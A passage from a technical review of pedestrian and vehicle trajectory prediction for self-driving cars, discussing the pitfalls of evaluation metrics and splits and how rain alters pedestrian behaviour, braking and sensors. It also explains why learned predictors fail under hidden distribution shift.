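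The comparison disadvantages the learned models in two ways. PECNet and SGNet don't assign probabilities to the paths they predict, so each model's single guess was a path picked at random from its predictions. All four learned models were also trained on older pedestrian datasets rather than the Tartu recordings, so some of their error may come from the change of place and sensors. Zabolotnii and colleagues deliberately chose recordings with little or no interference from the weather, so their results do not cover rain.

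More guesses can also make a forecast less useful. If a person is walking along the pavement and one of many predicted paths has her crossing the road, the planner may brake for no reason. Zabolotnii and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a model trained to optimise the closest of its many guesses learns the square root of the true probability density, which overstates rare outcomes. For example, if waiting is nine times as likely as crossing, the model would predict that it is only three times as likely.

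### Averages hide the cases that matter

Most pedestrians near a road do not cross it. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, recorded 93,162 pedestrian tracks during 74 hours of driving in southern Germany. Only 7% of the tracks crossed the road, and about 40% of those belonged to actors the researchers placed along the routes.

With such a mix, a predictor can get worse at the important cases while its average error falls. Suppose its error is 0.3 metres for people who don't cross and 4.6 metres for people who do, for an average of 0.60 metres. If a new version cuts the first error to 0.2 metres but raises the second to 5.6 metres, the average falls to 0.58 metres.

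Herman and colleagues argue that a score should reflect what the driving system needs from the forecast, and they derive theirs from how human drivers respond to pedestrians. In one of their recorded encounters, the driver braked to stay at least about two seconds from a collision at the car's current speed (20 metres at 36 km/h) while the pedestrian was in the car's path. By that standard, the same forecast error matters little for someone far down the pavement but could delay braking for someone at the kerb. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) lists later scores built on the same idea, which give more weight to errors that may affect the vehicle's decisions.

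### Random and deliberate splits

A model's score also depends on how researchers choose the test scenes. They commonly divide recordings at random into training and test sets, which gives both sets nearly the same mix of streets, traffic and weather. The score is then a fair estimate of accuracy on more recordings of the same kind, but a poor guide to accuracy in conditions that are rare in them. For example, if rain doubled a model's error on the Shifts data, the average error over a random test set would rise by only about 3%, because so few of the scenes are rainy. Random division can also put scenes from the same junction on the same afternoon in both sets, which makes the test easier.

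Navarro and colleagues compared random and deliberate splits of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. They trained four transformer predictors and a simple baseline, which uses only the past track of the vehicle it forecasts, once on each split. The table shows how much the average minFDE of the five models rose between the validation scenes, which resemble the training data, and the test scenes:

| Test scenes | Rise in minFDE |
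|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.6% |
| Most road users irrelevant to the vehicle's decisions, with those road users then removed | 21% |
| Highest safety relevance | 11% |
| Unusual road layouts | 13% |

A developer who had seen only the random split would have concluded that the models handle new scenes almost perfectly. But the larger figures don't measure unfamiliarity alone, because scenes with high safety relevance may be difficult even for a model trained on many of them. The road-layout test isolates unfamiliarity better, because its test scenes are mostly simple, straight roads. The baseline's final error was 4.5% lower on them than on the validation scenes, but all four transformers did worse.

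Distance errors and collisions also changed by different amounts. In the safety-relevant scenes, the average collision rate rose by 26%, more than twice the rise in minFDE. On the random test set, Wayformer's final error was 2.3 metres and the baseline's was 10.7 metres, yet Wayformer's collision rate was higher, at 6.1% against 4.6%. An inaccurate forecast can still have a low collision rate, because a path that is off by 10 metres may avoid everyone by ending in empty space.

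### From forecast error to driving

In all these tests, the recording fixes what happens next. On the road, the forecast affects what the ego vehicle does, and other people respond. The vehicle slows down if the forecast is that a pedestrian will cross, and she crosses, but if the forecast is that she will wait, it keeps its speed and she waits. Either forecast can be correct on the road, but only one can match the recording. Evaluation on recordings is called open-loop, and evaluation in which the vehicle acts on its forecasts is called closed-loop.

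Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether open-loop error predicts driving quality in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They trained predictors on 59,944 scenarios from a traffic simulator, then had eight of the predictors guide a simulated car among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to it. The car used one of two planners, either RVO, which treated each forecast as certain, or DESPOT, which allowed for uncertainty. They ran each predictor in 50 scenarios per experiment and scored the driving on a combination of safety, speed and smoothness.

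ADE on the recorded scenarios had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. DESPOT even seemed to drive better with predictors that had larger errors, a pattern that Tran and colleagues reject as implausible. When they measured ADE during the simulated drives, lower error was associated with better driving for both planners.

Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to the difference between recorded and actual reactions. With RVO, scoring the closest of several paths instead of a single path also removed 70% of the mismatch. The two explanations therefore overlap, and the percentages are not shares of a whole. The correlations rest on only eight predictors.

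Computing time also affected the driving score, because a slow forecast leaves the planner less time to find a good response. When the simulator ran in real time, constant velocity scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the transformer HiVT scored 0.62. With thirty times as long to compute, HiVT reached 0.75, still slightly below constant velocity (0.76) and constant acceleration (0.78).

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, reached a similar conclusion with real driving logs and larger models. They tested MTR, Wayformer, Autobot and smaller versions of each in the nuPlan simulator with two planners, one that used only the most likely path for each agent and one that prepared for several. They selected scenes in which the ego vehicle's path conflicted with another road user's. Higher open-loop accuracy did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases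 the planners drove at least as well with a model that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the full version. They also note that only 8 centimetres of error separate the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard.

The other road users in these simulations followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. This makes the predictors easier to compare, but it leaves out the reactions that Tran and colleagues found so important. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it helps for a forecast to stay consistent from one moment to the next, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this consistency and driving quality. The results may differ because Bouzidi and colleagues used planners that optimise a complete path, a type that Tran and colleagues say they had not tested.

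Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, also found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance across 9,059 real-world scenarios. Their alternative score uses a neural network to estimate how critical a scene is. The score depends mostly on accuracy in simple scenes and mostly on how widely the predicted paths spread in critical ones. They report that it tracks driving performance better than error alone. However, it measures spread as the area the predictions cover, which can grow without including the right options. A forecast that scatters a pedestrian's paths over the pavement would count as diverse even if none of them crossed the road.

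*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), however, reports that open-loop performance was a good proxy for closed-loop performance when researchers enlarged models of a single design. It notes that the studies with negative results compared different designs. Both findings can be true, because a lower error may be a useful sign of progress within one design but a poor way to choose between designs. All these comparisons vary the predictor or the planner rather than the weather, so we cannot use them to work out how much more dangerous a car becomes if rain adds half a metre to its forecast error.

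Closed-loop scores can also hide bad forecasts. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined driving models that choose the car's actions directly. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of nearby vehicles from the models' internal numbers. One type of model completed 99% of the distance to its goals in simulation, yet when a collision was close, the models often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the internal forecast, the plan they read from the model usually became safer.

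## How does rain change the way people walk, drive and appear to sensors?

Rain makes drivers slow down, lengthens braking distances and degrades the data from vehicle sensors. Its effect on pedestrians is less clear, because field studies have produced conflicting results on whether people walk faster or slower in the rain and whether they take more risks when they cross.

### Walking speed

Shi, Tam and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Rainfall Intensity on Pedestrian Speed-Flow Relationships*, put sprinklers over an outdoor test crosswalk in Hong Kong and filmed more than 120 recruits walking across it in both directions. Chang, Woo and Wang (2011), in *Analysis of Pedestrian Walking Speeds at Crosswalks in Taiwan*, filmed ordinary pedestrians at real junctions. Hosseinpour Eshkiknezhad, in *The Effect of Rain on Pedestrians Crossing Speed*, observed ordinary pedestrians at two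 junctions with traffic lights in Rasht, Iran, and *Evaluation of Factors Affecting Pedestrian Walking Speed in Pedestrianized Areas* did the same on busy car-free streets in Tehran.

The 15th percentile speed in the table is the speed that 15% of people are slower than. The Taiwanese averages are the ones Shi and colleagues quote.

| Place | Setting and sample | Effect of rain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
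| Hong Kong | Sprinklers, more than 120 recruits | Average falls from 1.26 to 0.91 m/s (28%) in heavy rain | Shi and colleagues |
| Taiwan | Cameras at junctions | Average falls from 1.22 to 0.85 m/s (30%) | Chang and colleagues |
| Tehran | 5,805 pedestrians on car-free streets | Average rises from 1.09 to 1.12 m/s (3%); 15th percentile from 0.79 to 0.99 m/s (25%) | *Evaluation of Factors Affecting Pedestrian Walking Speed in Pedestrianized Areas* |
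| Rasht | 4,381 pedestrians at two junctions | People cross faster; 15th percentile rises 3.0% for men and 21.5% for women | Hosseinpour Eshkiknezhad |

The Hong Kong experiment also shows how the effect grows with the rain. For a pedestrian with nobody in the way, Shi and colleagues fitted the speed V, in metres per minute, to the rainfall I, in millimetres per hour:

V(I) = exp(4.1817 · I^(−0.0147))

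Walking speed falls steeply at first as rain gets heavier, then levels off. Light rain of 1.75 millimetres per hour slowed people to 1.05 metres per second, and this was more than half of the slowdown seen at 20 millimetres per hour. Crowding slowed them further. In heavy rain, the average fell to 0.80 metres per second when 80 people a minute crossed each metre of width.

The recruits slowed down in the rain, while pedestrians in Iran sped up. This may be because the recruits had no reason to hurry, since they wore windbreakers and walked where the researchers told them to. However, people in Taiwan slowed down just as much while going about their own business.

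Another possible explanation is that rain changes who is on the street. In Tehran, average walking speed hardly changed, while the 15th percentile rose by a quarter. This would happen if slow walkers stayed at home, even if nobody walked any faster. *Pedestrians Crossing and Walking Speeds Analysis in Urban Areas* (Bargegol, Najafi Moghaddam Gilani and colleagues, 2022) measured 14,490 pedestrians in Rasht and found that women's speed falls with age and weight, so a wet street with fewer older people would have a higher average speed. Weather does affect how many people go out. In McGill University's *To walk or not to walk*, camera counts in nine cities rose by 23% when conditions changed from snow to dry. But that result is for snow, and none of these speed studies followed the same people through dry and wet days in ordinary traffic.

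For prediction, it matters whether rain only keeps slow walkers at home, which is a covariate shift, or makes the same person walk differently, which can be a conditional shift.

Umbrellas take up space, and people lift or tilt them to get past one another. Shi and colleagues let some recruits carry umbrellas but did not account for the proportion who did, so their figures combine the effects of rain and umbrellas.

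A change in walking speed causes little difficulty when a pedestrian is already moving, because her speed can be measured from her track. The track of a pedestrian standing at the kerb contains no walking speed, so the forecast has to rely on speeds learned from other people. Suppose a model trained on dry-weather recordings predicts that she will cross at 1.26 metres per second, but she sets off immediately at 0.91, the Hong Kong speed for heavy rain. After four seconds, the forecast will place her 1.4 metres too far along, even though it correctly predicted that she would cross.

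### Crossing and choice of route

Findings on risk-taking also conflict. Li and Fernie (2010), in *Pedestrian behavior and safety on a two-stage crossing*, used a rooftop camera to film an eight-lane road in Toronto that pedestrians had to cross in two stages, with a refuge island in the middle. In bad winter weather, pedestrians crossed less safely and obeyed the signals less often.

Ghadirzadeh, Mirbaha and Rassafi (2022), in *Analysing pedestrian–vehicle conflict behaviours at urban pedestrian crossings*, found instead that rain made pedestrians take fewer risks. They studied 752 pedestrians at five crossings in Qazvin, Iran, and modelled whether each person accepted a gap in the traffic. Their measure of danger included the time to collision, which averaged 4.27 seconds. This is how long the car and the pedestrian would take to meet if neither changed speed or direction. Rain had less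 effect than the strongest influences, which included the speed of the approaching car and whether the pedestrian had a child with them.

Both findings could be right. A person halfway across a wide road in a Toronto winter faces a second wait in the cold, which gives her a reason to ignore the signal. Someone in Qazvin who sees a car coming on a wet road may doubt that it can stop. *Influences of weather on pedestrian safety perception at mid-block crossing*, by Zhu, Graham and colleagues, offers some support for the second explanation. Participants in a virtual-reality model of a Hong Kong street judged crossing to be more dangerous in rain and fog, and rain had a larger effect at dusk than in daytime. However, the ratings measure perceived risk in a simulator, and people who feel more at risk may still cross.

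The earlier kerb example assumed that a downpour raises the share of people who step out from 30 to 50 in 100. Toronto's winter result suggests an increase, but Qazvin's suggests a decrease, and neither gives a percentage to replace the invented one. A predictor trained on dry days might therefore expect too few risky crossings in one city and too many in another, so developers can't correct for this with one general rule about rain.

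Weather may also change where people walk, though most of the evidence comes from snow and ice. *Pedestrians’ and bicyclists’ route choice during winter conditions* combines two surveys with an experiment. Pedestrians generally avoided slippery surfaces, and some left a path with very little snow or slush to walk on bare pavement. In the experiment, however, they did not avoid a partly icy surface. Muraleetharan, Meguro and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Winter Road Conditions and Signal Delay on Pedestrian Route Choice*, filmed pedestrians in a snowy Japanese city and found that they were very likely to cross on a green signal whatever the surface, so a clear signal can make behaviour predictable even on ice.

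Rain probably draws pedestrians towards shelter. *Examining the influence of urban design on cyclist route choice*, a thesis about cyclists in the Dutch city of Tilburg, notes that earlier studies found pedestrians chose their routes partly by how much shelter the buildings offered. The maps given to predictors do not show awnings or puddles, so a pedestrian who turns towards a covered doorway may seem to change direction for no reason.

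### Speed, distance and grip on wet roads

Drivers slow down in rain. The US Federal Highway Administration reports that average freeway speeds fall by 3 to 13% in light rain or snow and by 3 to 16% in heavy rain, and that average speeds on main urban roads fall by 10 to 25% when the surface is wet.

Britain's *Highway Code*, the official rules for road users, advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road and at least twice that on a wet one. At 72 km/h, these gaps are at least 40 and 80 metres. A model that assumes drivers follow this advice would overestimate the gaps if most drivers leave less.

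The reason for the advice is grip. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v · t + v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures the grip between tyres and road. Take 0.7 as a round figure for a dry road and 0.4 for a wet one. Worn tyres or standing water can reduce it further. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the distances are:

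| Speed | Reacting | Braking, dry | Braking, wet | Total, dry | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 15.0 m | 7.3 m | 12.7 m | 22.3 m | 27.7 m |
| 72 km/h | 30.0 m | 29.1 m | 51.0 m | 59.1 m | 81.0 m |

The wet road lengthens braking distance by 75% at any speed, but it increases total stopping distance by a larger percentage at high speed, because braking makes up more of the total.

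A driver can make up for the lost grip by slowing down. With the same friction values, a driver at 36 km/h must slow by about 14% to stop in the same distance as on a dry road, which is within the range of reductions for wet urban roads. At 108 km/h the driver must slow by about 20%, which is more than the largest average reduction reported for freeways in heavy rain. So drivers on fast roads probably recover only part of their safety margin, although the shortfall depends on the tyres and the surface.

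A wet road also limits how hard the self-driving car can brake. In the opening example, the car stopped gently by slowing 2 metres per second every second. A wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows almost twice that deceleration, so the gentle stop is unaffected. But an emergency stop from 10 metres per second, with the car braking as hard as the road allows, takes 12.7 metres instead of 7.3 on a dry road. The car must therefore start braking about half a second earlier to stop at the same point. A forecast that arrives just in time on a dry road can be too late on a wet one, even if it is equally accurate.

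Other vehicles' tracks show their lower speeds and longer gaps, but not how much grip their tires have. Until the driver brakes, a predictor tracking a car that approaches at a normal speed on a wet road has no direct evidence that the car will need longer to stop.

### What rain does to the sensors

Raindrops scatter some of the light in a lidar's pulses. Some of the scattered light returns to the sensor and can produce false points in empty air. Less light reaches pedestrians, so fewer points come back from them. This loss has a greater effect when a pedestrian is far away or wearing dark clothing, because the return is already weak. A wet road can also reflect the light away from the sensor.

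Cameras depend on contrast, which rain reduces by making distant people look fainter. Drops on the lens blur or hide part of the image, and headlights reflect off the wet road. Umbrellas and hoods may also hide the outline of the head and shoulders that a detector was trained to recognise.

Radar works better in rain because its much longer waves lose less energy over short distances. By the International Telecommunication Union's standard formula, rain at 20 millimetres per hour weakens a 77-gigahertz signal, a common frequency for car radar, by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre. A signal travels 80 metres to reach a pedestrian 40 metres away and return, so it loses only about a sixth of its power to the rain. But radar usually gives a coarser outline of a person than lidar or a camera, so it can confirm that something is there without showing much about the person's posture.

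Measuring how much rain impairs detection requires comparable scenes with and without rain, which a test on bad-weather images alone doesn't provide. In *t-RAIN*, a 2023 workshop paper, Marathe and Prabhu ran a standard image detector, trained on ordinary photographs, on 766 photographs of traffic in bad weather. They scored it by average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is high when a detector finds most of the people and raises few false alarms. For pedestrians, it scored 73.5 in rain, 73.3 in fog, 82.7 in snow and 59.7 in dust.

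The test had no clear-weather photographs of similar scenes, so these scores do not show how much rain lowers performance. The higher score for snow does not mean that snow is easier to see through, because the people in the snow pictures may have been closer or less crowded.

Tests in simulated rain may measure flaws in the simulation as much as the effect of rain. In the same paper, the detector scored only 29.7 on a generative model's images of pedestrians in rain, far below its score on real photographs. Marathe and Prabhu suggest that the image generator's privacy safeguards may have distorted the people in its pictures. Further training on the artificial images, which covered many kinds of weather, reduced the detector's pedestrian score on real bad-weather photographs from 70.3 to 54.3.

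### From poor detections to poor forecasts

When a detector misses a pedestrian in a few frames, the tracker has to either end her track or fill the gap. It commonly fills the gap by continuing her earlier motion. If she was standing at the kerb and stepped off during those frames, her track will show her standing still for longer than she did.

Trackers also tend to wait for several detections before they start a track, so that a false point in the rain does not become a phantom pedestrian. Suppose a tracker requires three detections in a row, receives ten frames a second, and the detector finds the pedestrian with the same probability p in each frame. The average number of frames before the track begins is

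(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p))

If the detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of frames, her track starts after 0.33 seconds. At 70% it starts after 0.64 seconds, and at 50% after 1.4 seconds. These detection rates are invented, but they show that the delay grows faster than the miss rate. A person who has just appeared from behind a van could be in the road before the predictor receives her track.

When only a few lidar points land on a person, the box that the detector draws around those points jitters from frame to frame, even if the person stands still.

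Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, measured how such errors affect current predictors. They point out that the tracks in Argoverse 2 are cleaner than those a car has on the road, because the developers combined and corrected the recordings afterwards. If a dataset's developers have removed the jitter from wet recordings, a test on them will show the effect of changed behaviour but miss much of the effect on the sensors.

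The researchers took five transformer predictors trained on the clean tracks and added random errors to the histories. The typical size of the error grew with distance, at one millimetre per metre. A pedestrian 40 metres away would therefore appear to move about by some 4 centimetres, and the speeds and headings received errors by the same rule. The table shows the results for DeMo++, a recent system near the top of the Argoverse 2 rankings:

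| Score | Clean tracks | With sensing noise | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final error, closest of six paths | 1.12 m | 1.39 m | 24% |
| Average error, closest of six paths | 0.61 m | 0.86 m | 41% |
| Final error, likeliest path | 3.70 m | 4.20 m | 14% |
| Share of misses | 12% | 16% | 33% |

A few centimetres of jitter added 0.27 metres to the final error, which is about the difference between MTR, from 2022, and the best 2025 system in the earlier Argoverse 2 comparison. This noise could therefore cancel several years of progress on the benchmark, although Salehi and colleagues call the models relatively robust to it.

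Their larger losses come from errors in the positions of hidden road users that other vehicles send to the car by radio (V2X). If the sending vehicle's estimate of its own location is wrong, the positions it reports are wrong too. When these errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres, DeMo++'s closest path ended 3.40 metres from the true position and its most likely path ended 9.03 metres away. Even for road users that the car's own sensors had seen for more than 90% of the history, the closest path's final error rose by 37%. This matters for rain only if shorter sensor range makes a car depend more on such messages.

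Models that ranked higher on clean data also tended to perform better on noisy data. When the data contained the same 2-metre errors, SIMPL, ranked 134th, had a final error of about 5 metres, while DeMo++ and QCNet had final errors below 4 metres.

Salehi and colleagues then tested two remedies on two of the models, with location errors of up to 5 metres. The first was a Kalman filter, which smooths a track by combining each new measurement with a guess that the agent kept its speed. The second was retraining the predictor on noisy tracks. Prediction errors still rose to as much as four times the clean level with the filter, but stayed within 1.5 times with retraining. The comparison may slightly favour retraining, because the filter was set for position errors of about 0.3 metres, much smaller than those in the hardest tests.

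These tests add artificial noise using the same formula in all weather, with random errors that average out to zero. Rain may also remove a person from several frames in a row or delay her track, and retraining on random jitter would not necessarily help with that. The results show that predictors are sensitive to track quality, but not how many metres of error rain adds.

### Three routes from rain to the forecast

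The predictor can respond to rain only through changes that affect its inputs. The table shows how much of each change appears in the observed history. The next section covers the mathematics of what the model can and cannot learn when the cause is hidden.

| Route | What rain changes | Visible in the observed history? | Evidence for rain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | Walking speed, willingness to cross, preferred route | Partly. A new walking speed shows once a person moves, but someone standing at the kerb gives little sign of a changed intention | Field studies, which disagree on the direction of the effect |
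| Vehicle physics | Grip and braking distance, and with them speeds and gaps | Partly. Lower speeds and longer gaps show, but grip does not until a vehicle brakes or skids | Official figures for speed; a calculation for braking |
| Sensor quality | Missed, late and jittery tracks | Partly. Jitter and missing frames can show, but a person the detector never finds has no track, and smoothing can hide the rest | Detection scores in rain with no clear-weather comparison; forecast losses only from artificial noise |

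## Why do learned predictors fail when behaviour changes?

A predictor that does not receive the weather as an input learns the average behaviour across the weather conditions in its training recordings. If nearly all the recordings are dry, that average is close to dry-weather behaviour, and the model keeps forecasting it when it rains. This happens even if the model is large and perfectly trained. Other failures come from flaws in the recordings, which may contain few examples of a behaviour, cover few kinds of street or include misleading patterns.

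### Averaging over hidden weather

For two kinds of weather, the rules of probability give

p(Y | X) = p(dry | X) · p(Y | X, dry) + p(rain | X) · p(Y | X, rain)

The model receives only X, so it can learn at most the average on the left-hand side. Training moves it towards that average because the negative log-likelihood is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings.

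Suppose that 20% of the people who stand in a certain position at the kerb step out on dry days, and 50% do so in rain. In the full Shifts training data, 15,618 of the 500,000 scenes (3.1%) carry a rain label. If a model trained on that mix of weather gets no clue to the weather from the tracks, it learns a crossing probability of

0.969 × 20% + 0.031 × 50% ≈ 21%

This prediction is correct for a pedestrian picked at random from the recordings, but it is 1 percentage point too high on a dry day and 29 points too low in the rain. The crossing rates are invented, and field studies have produced conflicting results on whether rain makes people more willing to take risks. If rain instead cut crossing to 10%, the model would learn a rate of about 20% and predict twice as many crossings in the rain as occurred.

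The tracks may contain a clue to the weather, which would change p(rain | X). Suppose slow traffic is five times as common in rain as in dry weather. When traffic is slow, the probability of rain rises from 3.1% to about 14%, and the model's predicted probability of crossing rises to 24%. That probability is still far below 50%, because the model has also learned that rain is rare.

Training does little to make the model learn to find such clues. In this example, the average loss over all recordings is 0.513 without knowledge of the weather and 0.506 with perfect knowledge, a 1.3% improvement. In the rainy scenes alone, the loss would fall by 23%, from 0.90 to 0.69, but there are too few of these scenes to affect the average much.

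### Changes that show in the track and changes that do not

Some changes in behaviour do not harm predictions, because they are already visible in the observed movement. If people usually walk at 1.4 metres per second and a pedestrian is walking steadily at 1.6, extrapolating her track correctly puts her 8 metres further on after five seconds. A model that reverts to the usual speed puts her at 7 metres, 1 metre short.

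A model may revert because doing so reduced its error in training. Measured speeds are noisy, and an unusually high measurement is often partly a mistake. If the true speeds and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a pedestrian's true speed is

1.4 + s² / (s² + n²) × (measured speed − 1.4)

where s is the standard deviation of walking speeds in the training data and n is that of the measurement error. If both are 0.1 metres per second, the model should go only halfway from the usual speed to the measured one. It would forecast 1.5 metres per second for the faster walker and be half a metre short after five seconds. In the training city, such errors cancel out across fast and slow walkers. In a city where most people walk at 1.6, they nearly all fall on the same side.

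In *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023) argue that a model has difficulty learning how future speed depends on observed speed if the pedestrians in its training data all move at a similar pace. They therefore start from a constant-velocity forecast and train a network to predict only the corrections. They report that this approach generalised better to unfamiliar datasets than earlier methods designed for robustness, which supports their explanation. They also warn against starting from typical paths in the training data, as some predictors do, because this applies the training data's speeds to new places.

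A pedestrian's past movement may not show that they have changed their mind about crossing. Two people standing at the kerb can have identical tracks, although one will step out and the other will wait. The model can correct its forecast once the first person moves, but by then the car has less time to stop. If the pedestrian in the opening example steps out after two seconds, the car is only 20 metres away. That is too close for the gentle stop, and an emergency stop on the wet road takes 12.7 metres, which leaves about 0.7 seconds to detect the movement and start braking.

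Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, examined which features of a scene are associated with large prediction errors at road intersections. The motion of the agent being predicted had a relatively strong effect. They also cite earlier work on predictors that use only the agent's past track and take little account of interactions. Such a model could follow a change in walking speed, but it would have almost no information for predicting the movement of someone who is standing still and watching the traffic.

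### Cues that only correlate with the outcome

A model may also rely on a feature that correlates with an outcome in the training data without causing it. Suppose most recordings of right turns come from junctions beside a full car park. The model could reduce its training error by treating parked cars as a sign of a right turn, and then miss right turns when the car park is empty.

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested how much forecasts depend on road users that should not matter. Annotators watched 20-second scenes from the Waymo validation data in a 3D viewer and had to mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including doubtful cases. If the ego vehicle was behind a queue of cars, they needed to mark only the car directly in front.

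Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if any of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of the agents in a scene were relevant on average. Relevant agents were on average 28 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Of the relevant agents, 24% were marked by only one person, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

The researchers then deleted agents from the models' input and kept the recorded future the same. They scored forecasts of the ego vehicle's path, because the cameras and lidar showed the scene from its position. If the deleted agents had no influence on the driver, a good forecast should barely change. The table shows the results of deleting every irrelevant agent. Errors are for the closest of six predicted paths, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. The change in each scene counts as positive whether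 the error rose or fell.

| Model | Parameters | Error before | Error after | Average change per scene | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 125 million | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 15 million | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 42 million | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

When the irrelevant agents were removed, the average error of MultiPath++ rose by only 5%, because its error fell in 43% of the scenes and this offset most of the increases elsewhere. The forecasts hardly changed in most scenes, but in a minority the error changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the removal.

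Three further versions, trained to forecast all agents rather than only the ego vehicle, changed by 25 to 35%. Averaged over all six models, the effect depended on which agents the researchers deleted:

| Deleted agents | Average change in error per scene |
|---|---|
| All relevant agents | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant agents | 0.131 m |
| Agents that were standing still | 0.089 m |
| As many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |

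The models did distinguish relevant agents from irrelevant ones. Deleting relevant agents changed the error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. But irrelevant agents are far more numerous, and deleting all of them had nearly the same effect as deleting all the relevant ones.

Some of these forecast changes are not evidence of misleading cues. Deleting most of the agents leaves an unusually empty street, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such scenes may be too rare in the training data. An agent can also be informative without influencing the driver. Cars waiting two lanes away may indicate a red light, and parked cars show where the edge of the road is. It is reasonable for a model to use these cars, even though its forecast changes when they are removed.

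Two other observations do suggest that the models relied on misleading cues. After the deletions, some forecasts broke the rules of the road even though the map was still in the input, so the models seem to have inferred where cars can drive partly from the other vehicles. Models that had trained for so long that their accuracy on new scenes had begun to fall were also more sensitive to the deletions, as one would expect if they had memorised accidental patterns.

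For the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts all agents, randomly removing stationary agents during training cut the original error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and the average change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Randomly removing any surrounding agents, moving or not, also cut the change, to 0.209 metres, but raised the original error to 0.948 metres. A later section covers methods that go further by building causal assumptions into training.

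Navarro and colleagues used the same labels to build their test, which removes irrelevant road users. Neither test involved rain. But if fewer people are out on a wet street, a model that depends on the number of bystanders could change its forecast for a driver who behaves just as they would on a dry day.

### Rare behaviour and unfamiliar streets

Even without misleading cues, a model can't learn much from a handful of examples. Suppose 20 training recordings show a child running up to a kerb, and in reality half of such children continue into the road. By chance, the share who do so in the recordings could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70%. Recordings of similar situations can help, but only if the behaviour in them is also similar.

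Large datasets can still contain few examples of a particular manoeuvre. In the Shifts training data, about 92 vehicles are tagged as moving forwards for every one tagged as moving backwards. Hagenus and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity", because recording enough rare events requires a huge increase in total data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) creates the extreme case by removing some manoeuvres from a model's training data and then testing the model on them.

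Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on random parts of the Waymo training set to measure how accuracy depends on the amount of data. The model's average error was 1.22 metres with 10% of the data, 0.95 metres with half and 0.90 metres with all of it. Going from 80 to 100% made almost no difference. These averages don't show how much of the improvement was in predicting rare behaviour, but they are consistent with a model that lacks examples.

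Models also learn the road layouts in their training data. Navarro and colleagues tested this by converting each map into a network of connected points, grouping similar networks and keeping the most distinctive groups out of training. The transformers did worse on these layouts, but the simple baseline, which does not receive the map or the surrounding traffic, did not. The drop in performance therefore probably came from how the transformers used those inputs.

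Hagenus and colleagues add that most recordings come from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia, so driving systems may fit conditions there too closely. They suggest training separate models for particular regions but report no measurements of the benefit.

### Misplaced confidence

A wrong forecast is less dangerous if the model also reports high uncertainty, because the vehicle can then slow down. But training rewards accurate probabilities only for inputs like those in the recordings. For other inputs, the network still produces paths and probabilities, and nothing in the training loss makes it report higher uncertainty.

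Malinin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores from single models and groups of five could separate familiar scenes in the Shifts dataset from shifted ones, which came from other cities and included wet weather. The models made larger errors in the shifted scenes, but their uncertainty scores were almost useless for identifying those scenes, with an AUROC between 49.2% and 52.8%, where 50% is chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the future may be so uncertain in every scene that any extra uncertainty from the shift is hidden.

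The same paper shows that groups of models can detect some shifts. In a separate task, predicting the weather, disagreement among the models separated familiar climates from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of up to 84%. The inputs were weather measurements and forecasts, so a new climate changed them directly. Shao and colleagues also found that groups of models helped to estimate uncertainty in traffic forecasts.

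However, comparing several models' forecasts won't reveal a change in the weather that leaves no trace in the tracks. Each model in the invented example would forecast a 21% chance of crossing whether the kerb was wet or dry, and the tracks from both conditions would be equally similar to the training data. No score calculated from the tracks alone could detect the rain better than chance.

### Would more data or a larger model solve the problem?

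The best evidence for using more data and larger models comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Its researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using 447,000 hours of human driving. The loss fell steadily as they increased computing power, model size and data together. For a given amount of computing, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so more of the effort should go into data. They suggest this is because a model needs many examples to cover the less common ways of driving.

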